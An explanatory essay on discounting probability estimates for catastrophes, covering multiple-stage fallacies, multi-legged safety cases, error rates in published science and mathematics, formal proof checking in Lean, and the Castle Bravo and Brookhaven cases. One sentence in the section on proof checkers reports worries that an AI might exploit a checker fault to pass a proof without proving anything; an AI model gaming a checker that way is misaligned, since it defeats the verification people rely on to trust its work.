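Some people think warnings about overconfidence have gone too far. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. In *Advancing Certainty* (2010), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, a writer using the name komponisto replied that this test is misleading because anyone would get tired and slip up. Komponisto suggested instead imagining that one's model of the world is loaded into a computer, which then produces the million answers.

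Komponisto also argued that doubt about a model is a belief like any other and needs reasons, and that science's past errors are a weak reason. If Lord Kelvin made a mistake, scientists should find it and stop making it, as programmers debug their code. His failure is then much weaker evidence about the reliability of present-day calculations.

Scott Alexander disagreed. He argued that physicists who know about Kelvin's mistakes should compare themselves with earlier scientists who knew about their own predecessors' mistakes. Those scientists may have included Kelvin, and they did not always succeed. Alexander suggested checking whether the predictions of the most rational physicists of 1950 had held up better by 2000 than those of their 1850 counterparts had by 1900. If not, modern physicists would have no grounds for expecting to do better. Kelvin's case supports Alexander, because later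 scientists mostly blamed his omission of radioactivity when his omission of convection was the bigger problem.

Running a calculation on a computer does not make the result reliable if the model is wrong. Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* quotes a creationist who put the probability of a living cell assembling by chance at one in 10^4,478,296 and concluded that a creator was all but certain. The arithmetic may well be correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that all the parts came together at random in one step, and a computer would repeat that mistake every time it ran the calculation.

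Komponisto was right, though, that general human fallibility cannot justify raising every tiny probability to some minimum. In the discussion below the post, one commenter considered the chance that a marble statue will wave its hand because its molecules all happen to move the same way. Surveys show that people who say they are 99% sure are often wrong, but physicists should not give the statue a 1% chance of waving for that reason. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who saw a statue wave should first suspect an elaborate prank. The possibility of a prank could justify a higher probability of seeing a statue appear to wave, but it does not make the molecular accident more likely.

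Doubt about one's own reasoning should lower confidence in some claims more than others. It moves a probability only toward the estimate one would use if the reasoning failed, so it lowers a nearly certain election forecast but does not change Bob's chance of winning the lottery. The chance that the reasoning fails also varies, since people are much better at checking whether 53 is prime than at explaining the origin of life.

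According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two rules. One requires people to lower their confidence unless they have independent reason to trust themselves, which would lead to scepticism about almost everything. The other requires this only if they have independent reason to think they are mistaken. The second rule largely satisfies komponisto's demand for reasons, and a known rate of serious errors in similar arguments would count as such a reason.

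### Disagreement as a measure of reliability

Disagreement can also be a reason for doubt. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends regularly split restaurant bills in their heads, and when they have disagreed in the past, they have been right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should be about equally confident in the two answers. **Epistemic modesty** is the general policy of giving one's own reasoning no more weight than that of equally qualified people.

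Unlike the friends, who have a long record of similar sums with known answers, experts who disagree about an unprecedented catastrophe have no such record, and they may judge each other's competence partly by who accepts the disputed argument. Elga has argued that if a dispute involves nearly all of a person's moral beliefs, setting those beliefs aside leaves too little to judge how reliable the person is. Something similar could happen in a dispute about the future if the two sides disagree about which past cases are comparable and which experts are worth listening to.

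Even when experts have no track record, disagreement among them limits how reliable they can be as a group. If experts split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, at most 60% of them are right. Agreement doesn't guarantee reliability, because everyone may share the same mistake. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than thirty years.

Analysts who defer to one another can also make their published estimates less useful as evidence. Suppose three analysts working alone would give probabilities of 90%, 30% and 30%, which average 50%. If the second hears the first's figure and moves to 60% before publishing, the published average becomes 60%, because the first analyst's opinion now counts one and a half times. Analysts can avoid this by publishing both the figure they reached alone and their revised figure after hearing from others.

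### Applying the argument to itself

Philosophers disagree about epistemic modesty, so those who accept it seem obliged to doubt it. Elga exempts principles of modesty from the doubt they recommend. Christensen thinks people should keep following such a principle even when they have good reason to doubt it, though they may then hold beliefs they suspect are irrational.

Ord and colleagues accepted that a similar objection applies to their own paper, since its argument for distrusting arguments could also be wrong. But even with a 90% chance that the paper is wrong, the probability in their example is about one in ten million, well above the experts' one in a billion. With a 99% chance, it is about one in 91 million. Even a reader who was 99.9% sure that the paper is wrong would arrive at about double the experts' figure.

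Since the formula is not in dispute, most of this doubt must concern the numbers, especially the fallback of one in 1,000. Giving that fallback a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise using the experts' own figure, produces an average fallback of about one in 10,000 and an overall probability of about one in ten million again. Doubting the paper in this way therefore amounts to choosing a lower fallback. If the report has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, a critic who wants to stay close to the experts' figure has to show that the chance of catastrophe would be well under one in a million even if the report were flawed.

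## Long chains of steps and several separate arguments

An argument's structure affects how likely it is to fail. An argument with six necessary steps fails if any one of them is wrong, while a conclusion that rests on two separate arguments may still hold if one of them fails. The arithmetic is simple in both cases, but people mostly get it wrong by treating related steps or arguments as independent.

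### Chains in which every step must hold

The probability that every step in a chain holds is

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂|S₁) × … × P(Sₙ|S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability of a step given that all earlier steps hold. Six steps at 90% give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 60% give under 5%. Two people who differ by 20 percentage points on each step can therefore reach final probabilities that differ by more than a factor of five. To be 90% sure of a six-step chain, someone has to be more than 98% sure of each step, on average.

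If the 80% is instead the probability of each step taken by itself, nobody can calculate the probability that all six steps hold without knowing how they are related. It is 26% if the steps are independent, 80% if they all hold or fail together, and zero if they are related so that at least one always fails. In safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe), engineers use the cautious rule that the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its steps. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for how to write such cases, describes the rule as sound but often highly conservative. Six steps with 1% doubt each leave at most 6% doubt about the conclusion. With 20% doubt each, the sum is 120%, so the rule puts no useful limit on the doubt.

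Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only the chance that the whole argument holds. If that chance is 26%, and the conclusion has a 10% chance of being true even if the argument fails, the conclusion's overall probability is about 34%. The product equals the overall probability only when the conclusion cannot be true unless every step holds.

### Forgetting to multiply

A reader who finds each step of an argument plausible tends to find the whole chain plausible. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured this tendency with university students who watched marbles being drawn from coloured boxes. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, or two given kinds from two boxes. On average, their estimates for single draws were 1 to 4 percentage points too high. Their estimates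 for pairs were about 17 to 22 points too high when they worked from memory. In the first experiment, about half of the estimates for pairs were higher than the same student's estimate for one of the two draws alone, although a pair can't be more likely than either of its draws.

More practice with the boxes made students better at ranking the pairs but did not reduce the overestimation. Most students who worked from memory seemed to average the two chances, giving more weight to the lower one. If the two draws have chances of 50% and 80%, the chance of both is 40%, but an average with four-fifths of the weight on the lower figure gives 56%. Students who could see their own estimates for the single boxes while judging the pairs overestimated by only about 8 points. Writing down the estimate for each step evidently helps, even for people who never do the multiplication on paper.

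Nilsson and colleagues tested only pairs. The problem should get worse with longer chains, since each step lowers the product of the probabilities but not necessarily their average. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reports an experiment in which people chose between gambles on single events and gambles on a series of them. They overrated the chance that all the events in a series would happen and underrated the chance that at least one would. The second error matters for safety. If a machine has six parts, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, there is a 26% chance that at least one will fail.

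### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who do multiply can make the opposite mistake. Yudkowsky calls it the **multiple-stage fallacy**, in which someone divides a claim into many stages, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies them into a very small number. The main example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, such as "Iowa and New Hampshire" and "Delegate accumulation". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

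By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, gave him about 75%. This suggests that Silver's figures for the last two stages were wrong, though it does not prove that 2% was too low in August, because Trump might have been lucky four times. Those figures should have described a Trump who had already won early states and outlasted most of his rivals, but Yudkowsky suspects that Silver was still picturing the Trump of 2015. Replacing them with the market's 75% would have tripled the original estimate, to nearly 5%.

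The error grows if one hidden cause affects every stage. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 20% chance. Before the race begins, the chance of passing any particular stage is 50%. But a candidate who passes the first is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 68%. If the candidate keeps passing, the chance rises to 76% for the third stage and almost 80% for the last two. The chance of passing all six is 13%, about eight times what Silver's method gives. Yudkowsky doubts that people can make this adjustment well even when they know they should, because imagining four surprising victories changes their minds less than seeing them would.

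He also warns against leaving out other routes to the same result, which amounts to setting the fallback probability to zero. He did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. More generally, people avoid probabilities close to 1. If a claim should get 90% and someone divides it into ten parts, each part needs about 99%. A person who thinks anything above 95% sounds overconfident will end up at 60% or lower. A sceptic can lower the estimate further by adding parts.

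Peter Bruce observes in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* that the number of stages is somewhat arbitrary. With Silver's 50% per stage, four stages would have given Trump 6% and seven would have given him 0.8%. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, suggest comparing Silver's 2% for Trump with the other candidates' chances. All 17 candidates had to attract attention, withstand scrutiny and collect delegates. If each had a 2% chance, the chance that any of them would win was only 34%. An equal division would give each about 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam concede that some of the stages seemed specific to Trump, so Silver could have answered that the others had better odds, but he would then have had to explain why the front-runner deserved only a third of an equal share.

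Silver's estimate rose to about 5% in September 2015, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and was still only 12 or 13% in early January. In May 2016 he published a review of what had gone wrong. He said he had turned "subjective odds" into percentages without a statistical model, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers too few cases to build one (Morris 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*). "We didn't just get unlucky," he wrote, as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. He added that a single event is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast, and that people might now overrate the next candidate like Trump. He had overcorrected himself, having criticised experts four years earlier for being too sure that another outsider, Herman Cain, would lose.

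Yudkowsky concluded that people should not reason in stages at all. His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had looked for other routes to success and found none that mattered. He admitted that his first version was flawed because its many categories for "other" problems together gave a 75% chance of failure, but he had since corrected this. He also argued that two examples were too few to condemn a method that businesses use all the time. To predict sales, for instance, a company multiplies together the shares of people who take each step toward a purchase.

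Kaufman is right that the method can work, but sales are an easy case. A company can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so its figures are already conditional. Nobody has such counts for cryonics. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the chances of revival. Allowing for every such possibility across some thirty probabilities would be very hard.

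The same problem can inflate an estimate when someone adds up many routes to an outcome. In the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a writer using the name TFD points out that small overestimates accumulate in the sum. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1% chance, the total is 10%, but someone who rates each at 5% will get 50%. TFD rarely sees anyone do this sum openly. More often, TFD says, people mention that there are many ways for something to happen, and their listeners overestimate the total themselves.

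These errors have opposite effects, so knowing that an estimate came from a chain of steps does not show whether it is too high or too low. It is probably too high if the author judged the whole chain by how plausible its steps sounded, and probably too low if the author multiplied a long list of cautious guesses. It is safer to make both kinds of estimate and look for the reason they differ than to trust either one. The same comparison is useful for Joseph Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises.

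### Several arguments for one conclusion

Engineers often support a safety claim with more than one argument, each called an **argument leg**. For the protection software at Sizewell B, one leg concerned the quality of the design process and another relied on analysing and testing the finished product. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, noted that engineers had combined arguments this way for years without any theory of how much confidence doing so adds.

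In the simplest case the doubts multiply. If two legs each give 90% confidence in a claim and are independent, together they give 99%, because there is only a 10% × 10% chance that both fail. Now suppose that half of each leg's 10% chance of failure comes from a mistake that would ruin both, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to do. This shared mistake has a 5% chance. Without it, each leg still has a 5.3% chance of failing for reasons of its own, so the chance that both fail is

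0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053

That is 5.3% instead of 1%. A third leg with the same weakness would reduce the 5.3% only to 5.0%, whereas a third independent leg would reduce the 1% to 0.1%.

Multiplying doubts can exaggerate the benefit of a second argument even when the two arguments share no weakness, because some of the confidence may predate both. Suppose someone was already 80% confident in a claim, and either argument alone would raise this to 90%. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 99% confidence, but by Bayes' theorem two independent arguments would raise it only to about 95%. Someone who started at 50% and would reach 90% with either argument would reach almost 99% with both.

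Bloomfield and Littlewood also analysed a single leg, using the earlier standard calculation in which 4,603 trials without a failure give 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of the calculation's assumptions, such as that the trials resemble real use, and, as in the worst-case bound, treat the claim as false if the assumptions are false. The remaining doubt is then 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 2%, roughly twice the original 1%. Another 4,603 successful trials would reduce it to 1.01%. Further trials of the same kind would barely reduce it, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether they resemble real use.

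A second leg can help with that doubt. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a testing leg gives 90% confidence if its assumptions hold, but there is a 10% chance that they don't, so confidence falls to 81%. With a second, similar leg, the result depends on the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If that chance is 10%, meaning they always fail together, confidence stays at 81%. It rises to 85.5% if the chance is 5%, and to 89.1% if the chance is 1%, as it would be if the two sets failed independently. It cannot exceed 90%, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously give two valid legs no more credit than one.

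A different kind of second leg raises confidence more. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what its formal specification requires. Such a proof shows that the program has no faults, provided the specification correctly captures what the engineers wanted. If there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. The proof and the testing leg together give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent.

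### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this combination of testing and proof in more detail. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities directly affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. The proof depends on the specification, and the tests depend on an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether the system responded correctly in each trial. Littlewood and Wright assumed that a wrong specification or oracle would let any system pass. The claim was again that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

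The benefit of the second leg depended heavily on whether the specification and the oracle were likely to be wrong together. In one case, an expert is 80% sure of the specification, the system passes 4,602 trials, and the proof is never wrong when the specification is correct. The remaining doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is certain to be right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is certain to be wrong too.

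Less extreme assumptions gave mixed results. In the most encouraging example, the doubt was 12% with either leg alone and 4.5% with both. But that expert put the chance that the specification and the oracle were both wrong at only 10%, below the 17.5% that independence would imply. In another example, the expert was 80% sure of each and put the chance that both were wrong at 10%, above the 4% that independence would imply. Doubt was then 12% with the proof alone, 7.4% with the tests alone and 6.2% with both, so adding the proof to the tests would have helped little.

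Adding a successful proof to successful trials can even lower confidence. In one case, an expert begins with 80% confidence. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 successful trials alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so adding the proof to the trials multiplies the doubt by almost ninety.

This happens in the example because the expert thought there was only about a 1% chance that the system had no faults. A proof based on a correct specification would almost certainly have exposed a fault, but a wrong specification would have let the system pass regardless. The successful proof therefore raised the chance that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. When the specification was wrong, the oracle was nearly always wrong too, which made the 10,006 successful trials worthless as evidence.

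Successful tests can also lower confidence by themselves. In another example, the expert was 99.6% sure that the system met the target, but expected it to fail about four times in 10,000 uses. The system had no failures in 17,921 trials, when about seven were expected. A broken oracle would explain this, so the probability that the oracle was broken rose from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also thought that an oracle and a specification were likely to be wrong together, and that a system built to a wrong specification was probably bad, so confidence in the system fell to 66.8%.

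Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. Some of the starting figures look implausible, including near-certainty that the specification was correct. The assumption that a wrong specification lets everything pass also strengthens the effect. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a supportive proof lowered confidence. Still, it is familiar from ordinary life that results better than anyone had reason to expect are partly evidence that the test is faulty. For example, a bathroom scale that shows the same weight every morning for a year is more likely to be stuck than to belong to someone with a perfectly steady weight.

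### What makes two arguments independent

Having two teams examine the same evidence protects against a slip by one of them, but both will be misled if the evidence is wrong. Using different evidence is better, though a proof and a set of tests can still fail together if the testers used the same faulty specification to decide which results were correct. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest looking for such connections by imagining that an assumption behind one argument turns out to be false, and asking whether this would reduce confidence in the other. It usually would, because engineers who discover that their tests did not resemble real use understand the system less well than they thought, and should wonder what else they misunderstood.

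For this reason Littlewood and Wright are sceptical of anyone who combines two arguments that each give 90% confidence and claims 99% without further justification. They cite research on programs written in several versions so that one version can catch another's errors, which found independence "extremely elusive". Abstract arguments that share a theory, a data set or an author seem to warrant the same scepticism.

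Engineers can reduce the overlap by designing the second leg around the known weaknesses of the first. If the main worry is that the specification misses something, they can judge the tests against the original engineering requirements instead. In the 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, each new argument similarly started from the supposition that the previous one was wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that a leg that avoids the other's assumptions will have to rely on weaker ones, and will probably need more evidence to reach the same confidence. In their example with two testing legs, making the assumptions independent raises confidence from 81% to 89.1%. Making them only half as likely to fail together as independent ones would add less than a further half a percentage point.

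## Errors found in published calculations, proofs and safety reports

To decide how far to discount a probability estimate, we need to estimate how likely the argument behind it is to fail. The mistakes that scientists and mathematicians regularly find in published work provide some evidence. This evidence is hard to interpret because it mixes trivial errors with fatal ones, omits errors that nobody has looked for, and comes mostly from fields that have little to do with catastrophes.

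### Retractions and arithmetic slips

Ord and colleagues started with retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a published paper. Cokol and colleagues reported in 2007 that the retraction rate in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, was 6.3 in 100,000. They also used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

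Journals retract more papers than they used to. Earlier studies cited in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) found 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, or three to thirteen times the MEDLINE rate. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* that the retraction rate doubles about every five years. A chart in The Scientist shows almost 8,000 retractions in 2023 from the health and basic life sciences alone.

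At that pace the rate rises sixteenfold in twenty years, and scientists have surely not become that much more careless. More people now look for problems in published papers, and paper mills, companies that sell fabricated research, have given them more to find. Fraud is a small worry in a safety report by honest physicists, so the retraction rate includes too much for this purpose. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to unintentional error, but paper mills produced most of their output later.

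The retraction rate also undercounts errors, because it misses those that nobody noticed or reported. Castillo-Ramirez writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) that knowledge of a mistake in mathematics is often passed on only by word of mouth among specialists, while the paper goes uncorrected. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. It is probably still a lower bound after retractions for fraud are excluded, because journals retract papers for honest mistakes only when the mistakes are serious and someone has pointed them out.

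Mistakes in arithmetic and copying are far more common. García-Berthou and Alcaraz found in 2004 that roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Audits of working spreadsheets have found errors in about 88% of them. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time, and they suggest that each simple calculation has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake. The spreadsheet audits are consistent with a rate of that order, since a spreadsheet with 1,000 formulas has an 86% chance of containing at least one error if each formula has a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

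Few of these slips would change anyone's conclusion, so few count as argument failures. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an attempt to separate minor mistakes from serious ones by running an AI checker on 2,500 papers from three leading venues for AI research. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in mathematics and formulas. Depending on the venue, between 24% and 36% of the papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake. Some of these may not have affected the results, because a wrong formula in a paper may be a typing error that the researchers never made in their actual calculation.

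### False theorems

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because proofs involve no measurements and a false theorem almost always results from an honest error of reasoning. Until recently, nobody could search the literature for such errors on a large scale, because checking a single paper could take a specialist weeks.

The group MathArena used an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to extract the main theorems from papers posted online and look for explicit counterexamples. The group verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Tim Gehrunger, a member of the group, reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

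| Most serious problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Theorem literally false, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Nearly two-thirds of the older papers contained a theorem that was false as written, but only about one in seventeen had a problem serious enough to count as argument failure. These papers may not have passed peer review. The search would have missed true theorems with faulty proofs, and false theorems for which the model found no counterexample.

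The improvement in the newer papers is uncertain, since 1.5% of 137 is just two papers. Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. But some of the newer work is AI-generated, and a model may miss more errors in arguments written by AI. In that case, the detected error rate would have fallen further than the true one.

Other searches have found roughly similar rates. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used software to screen over 65,000 mathematics papers and reported errors in 6.1% of those on category theory and 11.4% of those on dynamical systems. The papers with errors included seven by Euler, some by Fields Medal winners, and work by Rivin. Castillo-Ramirez had AI check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. The sample was not random, since one of the five was a paper that Castillo-Ramirez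 had co-written and had wondered about for some time.

Mathematics written by AI has errors too. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the total, but a day is not long to check 722 papers on unsolved problems. The withdrawals also came from one mistake, so they are better evidence of how errors spread through dependent papers than of how often the model makes them.

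Checking more papers by eye would not bring the error rate close to one in a billion. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) considers an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician could spend every day checking them and still miss the one with a subtle flaw. The same paper raises the possible objection that 99% would already be better than the published literature, which is true on MathArena's figures for the older papers.

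### What computer checking removes

A **formal proof** breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check against the rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly write such proofs in Lean, a programming language designed for this. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. Hales had announced a conventional proof in 1998, but after years of work the referees could say only that they were 99% certain of it. AI now does most of the writing of formal proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

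This kind of check would catch a sign error like the one in OpenAI's manuscripts, but it can miss a mistake in the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a type of number that includes zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

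People would soon notice that particular mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then goes through and the computer reports no errors. Readers may also assume that the code covers more than it does. According to Xena, around 38 of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers reports a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it covered more.

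Even experts often make mistakes when stating theorems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the field's leading journals into Lean by hand. They reviewed every translation and then had AI models audit it. The audit found mistakes in 11 translations. Another seven theorems were false as printed because they lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One gives an upper limit that includes the logarithm of a size. If the size is 1, the logarithm is zero, and the theorem then implies that a positive quantity is below zero. The theorem was obviously meant to cover only sizes of 2 or more.

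So when a formal statement and a published theorem disagree, the translation is at least as likely to be wrong as the theorem. In a much larger project, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an AI model has translated about 28,000 papers into Lean. The project lists 1,109 of them, about 4%, as having a key claim disproved, according to *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. DeepMind warns that a mismatch does not necessarily mean the paper is wrong, and that people still need to check whether the statements match. The number of seriously false theorems is probably well below 1,109.

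The software that checks proofs can also have faults. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them and exposed several in Lean's core checker and in other checkers, as Breitner describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a fault instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has seen no AI agent try this unless asked to. Programmers responded by writing more checkers independently of one another and by proving mathematically that some of them cannot accept a false proof.

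On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Sutherland recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by that evening all 175,187 files had compiled and two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof, while other checks were still running.

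The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct and explained why in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement of the hypothesis came from Lean's standard library, where specialists in number theory had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in the library. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them had themselves been mathematically verified in the way Breitner describes. The certificate could be wrong only if the specialists had misread a short and familiar definition or all these checkers shared a fault. Nobody has measured how often that happens, but the chance must be far below the error rates for ordinary papers.

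Such computer checks can only partly help safety arguments. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from assumptions about a bomb or a collider, but not that the assumptions describe the real one. It can bring the chance of a calculation error close to zero, but the theory and the model remain as doubtful as before.

### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo bomb's designers could have had every step of their calculation checked and still been wrong. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Los Alamos reports that the predicted yield was 6 to 7 megatons, while Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8.

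The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits an atom of lithium-6, the atom splits into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, and the tritium fuses with the deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. Only about 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7:

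⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

Splitting lithium-7 uses up energy, so slow neutrons cannot do it, but a fusion explosion produces many fast ones. The reaction supplied tritium that the designers had not counted on and released a neutron for further reactions. The additional fusion then released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. Ord and colleagues call the overlooked process the decay of lithium-7, but lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when something hits it.

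The predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons covered only uncertainty about quantities already in the model, so it made no allowance for a missing reaction. Anyone who had used the same model to calculate the chance of a 15-megaton explosion would probably have got a very small number, which would have been worthless for the same reason.

Ord and colleagues chose this case because the model failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often such models fail. The error was also only a factor of two to four. The case is good evidence that skilled physicists with strong reasons to be careful can omit something important, but weak evidence of how much worse than predicted the result of such an omission will be.

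### Thirty steps at Brookhaven

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began operating in 2000, some people worried that it might create a **strangelet**, a clump of "strange matter" containing a type of quark not found in ordinary atoms. If strange matter is more stable than normal matter, and if a strangelet had a negative charge and interacted readily enough, it could convert one atomic nucleus after another into strange matter until nothing was left of the Earth. People also worried about **vacuum decay**, in which a collision would tip empty space into a lower-energy state. A bubble of the new state would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

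Physicists answered both worries by pointing out that the Moon has survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays. This argument is weaker for strangelets, because one created when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would keep moving very fast and might pass through without interacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost at rest and have much longer to do damage.

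Dar, De Rújula and colleagues dealt with this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. The galaxy's magnetic fields would slow any strangelets made there, and newly forming stars would eventually absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would destroy those stars, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. The physicists calculated from the observed supernova rate that the chance of disaster was below one in 500 million for each year of operation.

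Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. At one in 1,000, the rate they suggest for simple calculations, it would have about a 3% chance. Both figures are far larger than the physicists' upper limit of one in 500 million, but they are chances that the argument fails, not chances of a disaster. If the argument had a 0.3% chance of failing, and a disaster would then have a one in a million chance of happening, the possible flaw would add about three in a billion to the risk, roughly as much as the physicists' upper limit. If a disaster would then have a one in 1,000 chance, it would add three in a million. Some mistakes might also do no harm, since an upper limit usually has some margin built in.

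Adrian Kent pointed out in 2004 that different versions of the paper, and Brookhaven's own report, misstated some of the probabilities, though these may have been typesetting errors. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a more interesting problem, which is that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If cosmic rays eventually destroy most planets, anyone alive to consider the question must be on a planet that has survived so far, and will see the same reassuring history as someone in a safe universe.

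Tegmark and Bostrom fixed the argument by looking at when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster was likely to have reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, so disasters must be rare. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original limit.

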